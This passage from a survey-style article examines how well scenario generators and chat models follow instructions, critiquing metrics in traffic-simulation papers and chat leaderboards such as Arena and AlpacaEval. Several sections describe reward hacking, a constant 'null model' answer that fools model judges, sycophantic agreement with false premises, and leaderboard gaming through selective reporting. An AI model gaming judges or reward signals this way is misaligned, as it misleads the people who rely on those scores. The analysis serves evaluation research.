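The code seems to contain another mistake. It is supposed to apply only when vehicle 1 is behind and to the left, but it appears to test whether vehicle 1 is to the right, since a larger sideways coordinate means further left in one of the worked examples given to GPT-4. If so, the loss is already zero when vehicle 1 starts on the left, so the diffusion model gets no guidance, and a vehicle that stays where it is would get a perfect rule score.

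In the researchers' other example of a failure, the user wants two vehicles to change to the rightmost lane, one after the other, and then turn right at an intersection. GPT-4's code penalises their distance from the lane to their right. It omits the turn, as Zhong and colleagues point out, and also the order of the lane changes. They attribute the missing turn to the lack of map information, and expect that more helper functions and examples could fix it. They separately list "cut in" as a concept that GPT-4 failed to understand. More map information would probably not have helped with "cut in", because GPT-4 already had functions for finding neighbouring lanes.

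These errors can be hard to see even in a published example that worked. The appendix prints the loss function for "vehicle 1 should collide with vehicle 2". Its comment describes a penalty for distances greater than the collision radius of 1 metre, but the code does the opposite, giving zero loss whenever the vehicles are more than 1 metre apart. Because the loss is constant at those distances, reversing its sign would still produce no gradient to pull the vehicles together. The vehicles did collide in the experiment, so the code that ran presumably differed from the printed version. A reader could still easily approve the printed version, because it runs without an error message and has a sensible name and a comment that correctly describes the intended penalty.

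CTG++ has no automatic way to detect such errors. The researchers suggest showing GPT-4 the simulation results so that it can repair its code. GPT-4 would probably detect that a requested crash never happened. It may not detect the missing lane change, because it would check the result against the same interpretation of "cut in" that produced the mistake.

### Several rules at once

Users can also specify rules without language. *SceneControl* (Lu, Wong and colleagues, 2024) lets them draw a polygon on a map and places new vehicles inside it. The system generates the starting positions of traffic, not its movement. It guides a diffusion model with constraints on regions, attributes such as speed or size, which existing vehicles to keep, collisions and staying on the road. Users can combine these constraints, for example to insert large, slow vehicles into one part of a junction. A polygon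 leaves little to misinterpret, so this approach mostly avoids the translation problem, but only for requests that users can draw or pick from a menu.

Lu and colleagues write that their approach "decouples realism from controllability". This is true of the training, because the same diffusion model works with any constraint, but the results may still involve a trade-off between the two. CTG has the same separation, and its realism still suffered when the rule required behavior far from that in the recordings.

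Traffic that satisfies one rule may do worse on everything the rule leaves out, so it is important to combine rules. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Direct Preference Optimization-Enhanced Multi-Guided Diffusion Model for Traffic Scenario Generation* with MuDi, a single diffusion model trained to work with different combinations of rules. The table compares MuDi with CTG++. The rule score is the final value of the loss that guided the traffic, so scores are comparable only within a row.

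| Rules applied | Rule score, CTG++ / MuDi | Off the road | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | 97.5 / 89.6 | 4.2% / 13.3% | 2.9% / 8.1% |
| No collision | 9.3 / 24.1 | 8.9% / 11.2% | 0.6% / 2.5% |
| No driving off the road | 54.1 / 52.9 | 2.5% / 2.8% | 5.5% / 8.3% |
| No collision, no driving off the road | 90.5 / 52.3 | 3.4% / 3.4% | 4.3% / 2.8% |
| All three | 162.7 / 153.5 | 2.6% / 2.1% | 3.9% / 0.2% |

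When the only rule is a target speed, MuDi has a better rule score than CTG++ but about three times as many vehicles off the road and almost three times as many collisions. In both systems, vehicles leave the road more often when the only rule bans collisions than when it bans leaving the road, and they collide more often under the off-road ban. When all three rules apply, MuDi does better than CTG++ on every measure in the table. An engineer who asks for a certain speed surely also wants the cars to stay on the road, but the rule score includes this only if someone adds it as another rule.

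These figures are for MuDi without access to the recorded future. Yu and colleagues also report a mode in which the model receives information about what the vehicles actually did next. This gives it an advantage, and its results for single rules are much better, with collisions at 0.2% under the no-collision rule.

Combined scores also don't show which rule the traffic broke. A loss of 153.5 for three rules could come almost entirely from one of them. The all-satisfied rate would be easier to interpret, but the main results of the CTG, CTG++ and MuDi papers include neither that rate nor the share of rules satisfied.

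Yu and colleagues then trained the model further on pairs of its own outputs, making the output with the better rule score more likely. With the two safety rules and information about the recorded future, the rule score improved from 52.4 to 43.5 and collisions fell from 0.20% to 0.03%, with no change in realism. With all three rules, the score improved from 152.1 to 138, but the realism measure (here, the average size of accelerations and jerk) worsened from 3.4 to 3.8. Training on a rule score should improve that score even if the rule is wrong. Such training therefore risks reward hacking, in which a model improves its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The separate counts of collisions and off-road driving are better evidence that the traffic improved.

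A correctly written rule can still give odd results on real data. Yu and colleagues found that 13.9% of the vehicles in the training recordings were already in a "collision", many of them parked slightly off the road. Models trained on these recordings learned to make parked cars drive off to avoid the "collision" they were already in. The researchers excluded such vehicles from training and from the results.

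### Checking the translation

In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process of turning a description into simulated traffic. GPT-5 turns the description into logical and arithmetic constraints. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints, then finds starting positions, speeds and accelerations for the vehicles other than the ego vehicle, which the self-driving system under test controls. The solver runs again as the scene unfolds because that system may do something unexpected.

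Rong and colleagues wrote their own programs to check the simulated traffic for each of 80 descriptions, 20 of which they used for development. The programs check whether the vehicles took the intended routes, whether the intended interaction took place (one car yields, for instance) and whether it began at the right distance or time. If GPT-5 leaves out the yielding when it translates a description into constraints, the traffic fails the check. Scoring the traffic against GPT-5's constraints would have counted such mistranslations as successes. A solver either satisfies its constraints, within some tolerance, or reports that it can't, so most of the remaining failures would have come from the ego vehicle's behaviour.

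Writing these checks by hand takes a lot of work, and the researchers call deriving them from natural language an open question. A language model could write them, but if it also writes the constraints, it may misread the description the same way both times. Checks from a different model, or from a person who has not seen the constraints, would be safer.

The test also leaves out much of what makes translation hard. The descriptions are very precise. One specifies where the other car stops and, when it starts to brake, how far each vehicle is from the point where their paths cross. All of them use one map and one other vehicle. They leave little room for a misunderstanding like the one over "cut in", so a high success rate would not show that GPT-5 can translate ordinary requests.

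Rong and colleagues also compared their system with a baseline, ProSim, a learned traffic model. ProSim can't process arbitrary descriptions, so they gave it waypoints from their own solver's plan. It succeeded less often, usually because it missed the precise timing. This shows that the solver-based system carries out a plan more accurately, but not that it translates descriptions better.

These results don't show how often GPT-5's translation causes a failure. The researchers wrote constraints by hand for only four scenarios, to rule out language-model errors while testing how much it helps to run the solver repeatedly. Repeated solving had a 23% higher success rate than a fixed plan. Writing constraints by hand for all 80 descriptions, and comparing their success rate with that of GPT-5's constraints, would give a direct estimate of how much the translation lowers success.

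## Command conformity in driving test scenarios

OmniTester and AutoScenario build a driving test from scratch, including the road, which most of the systems above take from a map. Qiujing Lu and colleagues coined the term "command conformity" in the two papers on these systems.

### From a request to a scene

*Multimodal Large Language Model Driven Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* presents OmniTester. When a user types "Generate 5 scenarios with a fork", a language model called the interpreter first writes a description of each scene, such as a main road that splits in two at a slight angle. The descriptions can be very detailed. When asked for intersections, the interpreter described Pine Street, a three-lane road that forks into two-lane Oak Avenue and Cedar Lane, and added trees that partly block the view.

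A second component turns the description into two files, one listing points and the other listing the road segments between them and how many lanes each has. A tool from SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, converts the files into a road network. When the researchers made the language model write the network itself, none of the scenes loaded.

A third component chooses a starting segment, a final segment and a departure time for the self-driving car and every other vehicle. For example, [e0, e5, 6.5] describes a vehicle that leaves segment e0 at 6.5 seconds and drives to e5. Another SUMO tool works out the route. If no route exists, a language model receives the error message and corrects the trip.

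The prompt for this third component also contains a fixed instruction to put as many vehicles near the self-driving car as possible. This makes the tests harder, which engineers usually want, but it would conflict with a request for an empty road.

### Counting lanes and vehicles

The researchers scored OmniTester on three requests (general road scenes, intersections and forks), with ten scenes for each. The success rate is the share of single attempts that produced correctly formatted files SUMO could load.

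| OmniTester | General | Intersection | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene type correct | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Number of lanes correct | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Number of vehicles correct | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Success rate | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Three of the ten general scenes failed on the first attempt, yet all three accuracies for general scenes are 1. The accuracies must either leave out failed attempts or include repeated ones. If they cover only the scenes that loaded, each 0.9 is probably 7 out of 8. The command conformity rate defined at the start counts a failed attempt as 0, so it would be 0.7 for general scenes and 0.7 for intersections. For forks it would be 0.7 if the two errors occurred in the same scene and 0.6 if they didn't. Retrying helped a lot in a separate test, where every scene loaded within three attempts.

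Ten scenes per request is also a small sample. A system with a true error rate of 26% would still get all ten right about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

The bigger problem is that the researchers checked the numbers of lanes and vehicles against the interpreter's description, but a request for a fork doesn't mention either number. Two of the three accuracies therefore measure whether OmniTester followed its own description. Only the scene type comes from the user, and it is easy to match. Pine Street was a response to a request for intersections, but it would also pass as a fork, and presumably as a general road scene.

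The paper does not specify whether people or a program did the counting. This could matter for lanes, because OmniTester stores the two directions of a road as separate segments. A road with "four lanes (two each direction)" becomes two segments with two lanes each, so a program that read only one segment would report an error that a person looking at the picture would not.

The researchers mention some confusion about the exact number of lanes, which they attribute to hallucination by the language model. But the table contains only one such mistake, while 7 of the 30 first attempts failed, mostly because of formatting errors such as a stray "#". The researchers give no baseline for conformity. They compare OmniTester with RandomTrip, a SUMO tool that chooses trips at random, but only on how difficult the scenes are for a self-driving car.

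AutoScenario, the system in *Realistic Corner Case Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Large Language Model*, also accepts photographs, videos and crash reports. Its interpreters describe the road, static objects, road users and weather, and other components then build a 3D scene in the driving simulator CARLA. The conformity test again compares the scene with the interpreters' description.

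| AutoScenario | General | Intersection | Construction zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene type correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle attributes correct | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Static object attributes correct | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Success rate | 0.87 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The vehicle attributes include number and colour, which may be why the scores are lower than OmniTester's for number alone. About a third of the vehicle attributes are wrong at intersections and in construction zones, so the researchers' summary that accuracy is high "in most cases" is a bit generous. Scores for static objects are higher, but AutoScenario's prompt allows only four types, which leaves few ways to pick the wrong one: cones, barriers and two warning signs. The paper doesn't report how many scenes this test used or give a baseline for conformity.

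### Mistakes in the description

AutoScenario's video interpreter was not very accurate at estimating how far the car with the camera had driven. If it estimated 30 metres when the car had driven 60, the other components could build exactly 30 metres of road and get a perfect conformity score. The researchers gave the interpreter depth maps, which record how far away each part of the picture is, and code that uses them to calculate the distance driven. They report a significant improvement but no figures. They also had to change the prompt for photographs, because the interpreter misread the road layout in scenes with many buildings and vehicles.

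Another of their tests compares the generated scene with the original photograph. The interpreter describes both, an OpenAI model converts each description into a vector that represents its meaning, and a program computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The average similarity of the overall descriptions was 0.93 when the generated scene was viewed from the driver's position and 0.94 when it was viewed from above.

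These scores are hard to interpret. The same interpreter describes both pictures, so if it overlooks a cyclist in the photograph and the generated scene has no cyclist, the descriptions will agree. Two descriptions of unrelated streets may also be very similar when they are written in the same format. The researchers don't report the similarity between a generated scene and the wrong photograph, which would show how much of the 0.93 comes from the shared format and subject.

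### A judge inside the loop

OmniTester also uses a language model to judge whether each finished scene fits the user's testing intention, mainly by looking at how the other vehicles behave. If the scene doesn't fit, OmniTester adds the judge's reasons to the prompt and generates the scene again.

Such a judge can improve the scenes, but its verdicts are a poor final score. Suppose a share $p$ of newly generated scenes fit the request. The judge accepts a fitting scene with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, and the system keeps generating until the judge accepts. If the attempts are independent, then

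$$\text{share of accepted scenes that fit} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, this share is 0.54/0.66, or about 82%. The judge is useful because it raises the share from 60%. But its own score for the system is 100%, because it accepted every finished scene, including those with errors it missed.

The gap is larger when the generator and the judge share a misunderstanding. If both took "cut in" to mean "overtake", as GPT-4 seemed to in CTG++, the judge would accept nearly all the wrong scenes, regenerating them would not help, and the score would still be 100%. The judge's feedback makes this worse, because each new attempt responds to that particular judge's objections.

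OmniTester's conformity table reports counts rather than the judge's verdicts. This avoids the problem if the judge did not do the counting. The researchers didn't test how often the judge is right, or how much worse the scenes would be without it. To find out, people could grade a random sample of accepted and rejected scenes without knowing which were which.

### The same request in other words

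An engineer who wants a fork might instead ask for "five scenes where the road divides". A system that works for one wording may fail for another with the same meaning, and a test with one request per scene type can't reveal this.

*Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote to interpret scene descriptions. A language model works out the elements of the scene, such as the weather and the road layout, along several lines of reasoning, and the system keeps the most consistent answer. This should reduce random differences between runs with the same wording, but it would not help if a different wording led the model to the same wrong answer almost every time.

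Scenes made from equivalent requests should all match whatever the user specified, but they can differ in other ways. OmniTester is supposed to produce varied scenes, because repeating the same fork would make a poor set of tests. To measure sensitivity to paraphrase, researchers could write several versions of each command and calculate the share of commands for which every version produces a conforming scene.

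They would also need to run the same wording repeatedly. If a system succeeds 80% of the time and its failures are random, two runs with the same wording will both succeed only 64% of the time. If two runs with different wordings both succeeded only 50% of the time, the 14-point difference would be an effect of wording.

### Matching a recorded drive

Another way to score conformity is to give the system an instruction that describes a real drive and measure how much closer the simulation gets to the recording. *Promptable Closed-loop Traffic Simulation* (2024) does this for ProSim, the traffic model that served as Rong and colleagues' baseline. ProSim receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, then simulates the next 8 seconds. The error is the average distance between where the vehicles and other road users are in the simulation and where they were in the recording. The score is

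$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{error without instructions} - \text{error with instructions}}{\text{error without instructions}} \times 100\%.$$

The instructions come from the recording. A goal point is a place a vehicle reached at a certain time, and a route sketch is a rough version of its path. An action tag is a label such as "left turn" or "accelerate", with a start and end time. A language model turned the tags into sentences for the text instructions. ProSim received half of the available instructions in each test scene.

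| Instructions | Average error (m) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (calculated from the other rows) | 0.95 | – |
| Text | 0.69 | 27% |
| Action tags | 0.67 | 29% |
| Route sketches | 0.51 | 46% |
| Goal points | 0.39 | 59% |
| All four | 0.29 | 70% |

The baseline is the same model without instructions, so comparison with a weaker model cannot inflate the gain. But the gain depends on how much information an instruction contains as well as on how well ProSim follows it. A goal point gives a vehicle's position at a certain time, while "turn left" leaves its speed and exact path open. A car that obeys the text perfectly but turns a second early still has an error. The 27% gain for text is therefore not the share of text instructions that ProSim follows. The comparison between text and tags is more useful, because the sentences are based on the tags. Their gains are nearly equal, which suggests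 that ProSim loses little when it reads a sentence instead of a tag.

An instruction barely reduces the error when the model already predicts the requested action, such as a left turn by a car in a left-turn lane, even though the car does what the user asked. The labels also contain mistakes. People checked samples of 100 labels for each type of action, and the researchers rewrote the labelling rules until at least 85% of a sample passed. A wrong label leads to a wrong instruction, and a model that follows it deviates from the recording.

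Adding text to goal points lowers the gain from 59% to 37%, but adding text to the other three instruction types together raises it from 62% to 70%. The researchers describe the gains as consistent and do not explain the difference. In a separate case study, they gave one car a goal point to the left and a text instruction to turn right. The car headed for the goal point instead of turning right. They guess that explicit positions reduce the training error more effectively, so the model learns to rely on them. Such conflicts don't appear in the main test, where all the instructions describe the same drive.

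The main limitation for testing is that the gain is undefined without a recorded drive that matches the instruction. This rules out cases where an engineer may want a car to turn right where the real one turned left, or to do something dangerous that no car in the dataset did.

### Shuffled instructions

*ScenarioControl* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses measures that depend less on matching one exact drive. The system takes text or a dashcam photograph and generates a road layout and the starting positions of vehicles within a 64-metre square. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to caption overhead pictures of recorded scenes for training and evaluation.

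Their first measure, cosine control similarity, is about whether the scene changes in the direction of the instruction. They define it in words in the main text, but the cosine of two vectors has a standard formula. If $u$ represents the requested change and $v$ the change in the scene, then

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if the changes have the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In a simplified example, the first number is additional vehicles and the second is additional lanes. If the user asks for $(2, 1)$ and the scene changes by $(1, 0)$, the similarity is $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. If the scene changes by $(4, 2)$, the similarity is 1, although the scene gains twice as many vehicles and lanes as the user asked for. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the size of the change, so it can't replace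 counting.

The second measure, the shuffled perturbation gap, compares the results for correct instructions with those for randomly shuffled ones. A simple version takes a similarity score $s$, the instructions $c_i$ and the scenes $x_i$ generated from them, and gives each scene another scene's instruction $c_{\pi(i)}$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[s(c_i, x_i) - s(c_{\pi(i)}, x_i)\Big].$$

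If a model's scenes don't depend on its instructions, they match the wrong instructions as well as the right ones on average, so the expected gap is zero, even if every scene is realistic and all the similarity scores are high. A large gap therefore can't be explained only by what driving scenes and their descriptions have in common.

Gao and colleagues compared ScenarioControl with Scenario Dreamer, an earlier model without text control, on data from Waymo, the self-driving car company. They scored the overall scene, the lanes and the road users ("agents") separately.

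| | Overall scene | Lanes | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScenarioControl, similarity | 0.995 | 0.674 | 0.359 |
| ScenarioControl, shuffled gap | 0.017 | 0.620 | 0.353 |
| Scenario Dreamer, similarity | 0.992 | 0.328 | 0.226 |
| Scenario Dreamer, shuffled gap | 0.012 | 0.278 | 0.208 |

ScenarioControl's similarity for the overall scene is 0.995, but the gap is only 0.017. If the gap is a plain difference, as in the formula above, the wrong instructions would still score about 0.978. The lane and agent scores are lower but are better evidence of control. When the instructions are wrong, most of the similarity disappears for lanes and nearly all of it for agents, although the agent similarity is only 0.359 with the right instructions.

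The researchers also tried other ways of feeding the text into the model, on a different dataset. With one of them, windowed attention, similarity was only 0.09 for lanes and 0.06 for agents, so the text had hardly any control over either. Similarity for the overall scene was still 0.97. AutoScenario's 0.93 is a different measure, but it has no shuffled comparison, so it could also be high despite little control.

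A third measure, control sensitivity correlation, shows whether larger differences between instructions go with larger differences between scenes. For ScenarioControl it is 0.76 for the overall scene, 0.52 for lanes and 0.21 for agents. The overall scene therefore does respond to the instruction, but the similarity score barely reflects this because it is so close to 1 for every scene.

A model can have a positive gap without using the text. Scenario Dreamer, which has no text control, has a gap of 0.278 for lanes. It normally receives the number of lanes and vehicles as separate inputs, and the gap probably arose because these numbers carried some of the same information as the captions. To isolate the effect of the words, researchers would have to keep such inputs fixed and shuffle only the text.

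Shuffling is also a fairly easy test. Two random captions may differ in road type, amount of traffic and whether pedestrians are present, so a model that responds only to the word "intersection" can do better with the right caption than with a random one. A model that always generates one lane too few can also have a large gap, because its scenes still vary with the instruction.

Changing a single detail in the command, such as "three lanes" to "two lanes", would be a harder test. In a demonstration on Gao and colleagues' project page, visitors can change the type of intersection, the presence of pedestrians or the number of lanes and see new scenes. A program could generate many pairs of scenes from commands that differ only in the number of lanes, then count how often the lane count changes to the requested number while the type of intersection stays the same.

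## Win rates for chat models

Counting works for "three lanes", but instructions to chat models often name nothing to count. If a user types "help me tell my landlord that the heating is broken again, without sounding rude", a program could check that the answer mentions heating, but that would hardly separate a good letter from a bad one. Developers therefore came to rank chat models mainly by preference rates, or win rates. Two became standard, one based on public votes on the website Chatbot Arena and the other on a model judge's verdicts on a test called AlpacaEval.

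### Votes between two anonymous answers

On Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, a visitor types a prompt and two models chosen by the site answer side by side, as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which keeps their reputations from influencing it (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site had about 240,000 votes when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described its method. By 22 November 2026, the site, now called Arena, listed 9.24 million votes on 427 models for text alone (Arena, 2026).

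Unlike the raters in the traffic studies, an Arena voter has usually written the prompt, so they can judge the answers against what they wanted, including anything they didn't write down. For example, a tenant who asks for a letter to their landlord knows how firm it should be and what that landlord would find rude. This knowledge can affect the vote even if it isn't in the prompt or any list of criteria, which is the best argument for preference rates. Arena has since limited voting on videos to the prompt's author as well. Other users of the chat service Discord could vote on them until March 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

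People can misjudge answers to their own prompts. A tenant who asks for a letter may not notice that the more confident version gets the law wrong. Some visitors presumably test the models with riddles and have no use for the answer, so their votes are weak evidence of what a real user would want.

### Bradley–Terry ratings

A plain win rate depends on the opponents, which is why LCTGen did so well against TrafficGen and so badly against RealGen. Arena corrects for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chat model $i$ a strength $b_i$ and assumes that

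$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(b_i - b_j))}.$$

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Winning half the votes against strong models then gives a higher strength than winning half against weak ones. Arena publishes the strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and simply stretches the numbers, so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

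A 100-point gap gives a win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25}) \approx 64\%$, and a 200-point gap gives 76%.

The Bradley–Terry model also predicts results for pairs that were never compared directly, because the odds multiply. Raters preferred InteractTraj to LCTGen in 73.7% of comparisons (odds of 2.8 to 1) and LCTGen to TrafficGen in about 90.5% (9.5 to 1). The model therefore predicts that they would prefer InteractTraj to TrafficGen at odds of about 27 to 1, or 96% of the time. This assumes that a single scale of strength holds across all the comparisons, which is doubtful here because the commands and the raters differed. The assumption can also fail for chat models. If one writes better poems and another writes better code, the winner depends on what people ask for.

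A rating is relative, like a plain win rate, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. The "both are bad" button collects information about how often models fail outright, but the rating formula does not use it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* argues that voters' standards have been rising, and a rise that affected all models equally would not change the ratings.

The top models on Arena now have similar ratings. In late November 2026, the first ten were within 26 points of one another, so the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, should beat the tenth in only about 54% of votes. Its 7-point lead over the second corresponds to a 51% win rate. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, gives a margin of error of ±10 points for the leader and ±5 for the runner-up, so their order is uncertain. For this reason, Arena now shows a range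 of possible ranks next to each model's rank. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points below the leader, should win about 22% of votes against it. Many prompts are probably so easy that both answers are fine, and the vote then depends on taste or chance.

### AlpacaEval and the length of answers

Developers can't collect thousands of votes on every version of a model, so AlpacaEval uses a model as the judge. The evaluated model and a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same fixed set of 805 instructions. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers to each instruction and gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the reference model scores 50% against itself.

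*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the length of a model's answers can easily change its win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction predicts the judge's verdict from three terms. For an evaluated model $m$, a reference model $r$ and an instruction $x$,

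$$P(m \text{ beats } r) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_r}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh(d/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_r)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),$$

where $\text{logistic}(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, $d$ is how much longer $m$'s answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ represents how difficult the instruction is. The tanh function flattens out, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. After fitting the other numbers to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities. This estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

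Suppose the model term is −0.4, $\phi_m$ is 1, the instruction term is 0, and the evaluated model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was winning only because its answer was longer.

With the length correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on the prompt, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% without it. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same models. The correlation with Arena's rankings increased from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, which is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). Arena did not adjust its ratings for length at the time, so the increase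 also suggests that the judge favored long answers more than the voters did.

Length still has some effect on win rates after they are corrected for it. Claude 2.1 still scored 18.2% when told to be concise and 30.3% when told to be detailed. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers moved a model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length they asked for.

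The length correction has a more basic problem when it is used to measure controllability. If a user asks for 50 words and one model writes 50 while the other writes 200, the difference in length is a good reason to prefer the first answer. The correction estimates which answer would win if both were the same length, so it removes the difference the user cared about.

### A constant answer that wins

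*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same text in response to every instruction. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, two other tests with model judges.

One text can't follow 805 different instructions, so its wins reflect only its effect on the judge. The length correction doesn't help, because it removes only the part of the verdict associated with length.

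The researchers designed the null model's text to cheat, and an ordinary model would be very unlikely to produce it by accident. Weaker versions of the trick are a more realistic worry, because a model trained on a judge's verdicts could learn them through reward hacking. The researchers also warn that someone could use a language model to write cheating answers that are harder to spot. Reading a few winning answers would expose the null model, but might not expose these subtler attempts.

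### What else moves a preference

Formatting affects human voters as well. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran Arena, introduced "style control". It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and list items:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \text{logistic}\Big(b_i - b_j + \sum_k \beta_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})\Big).$$

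Here $x_{ik}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in model $i$'s answer, and $\beta_k$ is that feature's effect on the votes. The ranking uses only the strengths $b$, as if both answers had the same style. On hard prompts, this adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first and Llama 3.1 405B to third. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the style features, because newer models had become more expressive.

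Style control has the same weakness as length control. Voters may like a numbered list because it makes a recipe easier to follow, or because they asked for one.

The order of answers can sway people as well as model judges. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers. In May, Arena began correcting for both effects. The preference for the same company may not be entirely a bias, though, since users partway through a conversation may want the next answer to fit the earlier ones.

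Agreement with the user is harder to correct for. When a question assumes something false, an answer that points out the mistake may lose to one that accepts it. Counting headings or emojis cannot detect this; someone has to know which answer is right. Arena tested more than 80 models on questions with nonsensical premises and found that the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. The test did not involve voters, but the models differed enough that a preference for agreement could change their ranking.

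Model judges may also give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. This bias is a particular concern for AlpacaEval because GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference. If it scores its own style higher, every other model's win rate is too low, though the effect is smaller for models trained to imitate GPT-4. The length regression has no term for similarity to the judge's answers. Repeating the evaluation with a judge from another developer would help test for this bias.

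### Agreement on rankings and on single answers

A correlation of 0.98 with Arena sounds as if the judge almost always agreed with people, but it compares rankings of models, not verdicts on answers. Suppose people prefer A's answer to B's in 60% of pairs, and so does the judge, but their choices are otherwise unrelated. They agree on

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52,$$

or 52% of pairs, barely more than two coin tosses would. Both still rank A first. Such a judge could be good enough for choosing a model, but it would be nearly useless for choosing between two particular answers.

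The correlation also comes from models that nobody had built to fool the judge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena-Hard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena, yet the null model did very well on the automatic version of Arena-Hard.

How often a judge should agree with a voter depends on how often people agree with one another. Chiang and colleagues report good agreement between Arena's voters and expert raters. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer made up a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Neither source is neutral, since Chiang and colleagues built Arena and Surge AI sells human evaluation. The 52% is hard to interpret without knowing how Surge AI chose the votes and whether it counted "tie" against "A is better" as a disagreement. If the answers in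 most pairs were about equally good, even careful raters would often disagree.

### Private tests and published scores

Singh and colleagues combined several sources of Arena data, covering 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some developers could privately test many variants of an unreleased model and then publish only one variant's score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

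Every rating contains some random error, so the highest of several ratings is too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* demonstrates this with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that this 17-point difference is within the margin of error. With margins of about ±21, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. But the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from this error.

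The size of the benefit is less clear. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 10 variants gained about 100 points, while testing 20 gained about 50. LMArena replies that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 variants is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. The two figures therefore imply different standard deviations, 65 and 27 points, which supports LMArena's point. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

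Collecting new votes corrects only for luck. Variants can also really differ, as two versions of Aya-Vision-32B probably did when they scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena thinks it is good if the site helps developers find their best model. But other things also affect votes, so the variant that wins the most votes may not be the one that best does what users ask.

Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena to win human preference. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version to the site. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first reply to Singh and colleagues skipped what he considered the most interesting point, that developers who can quietly discard low scores have a strong incentive to game the ranking.

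Singh and colleagues also criticise how Arena distributes its data. Developers receive the prompts that their models answer. Google got an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together got 29.7%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

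### Arena in late 2026

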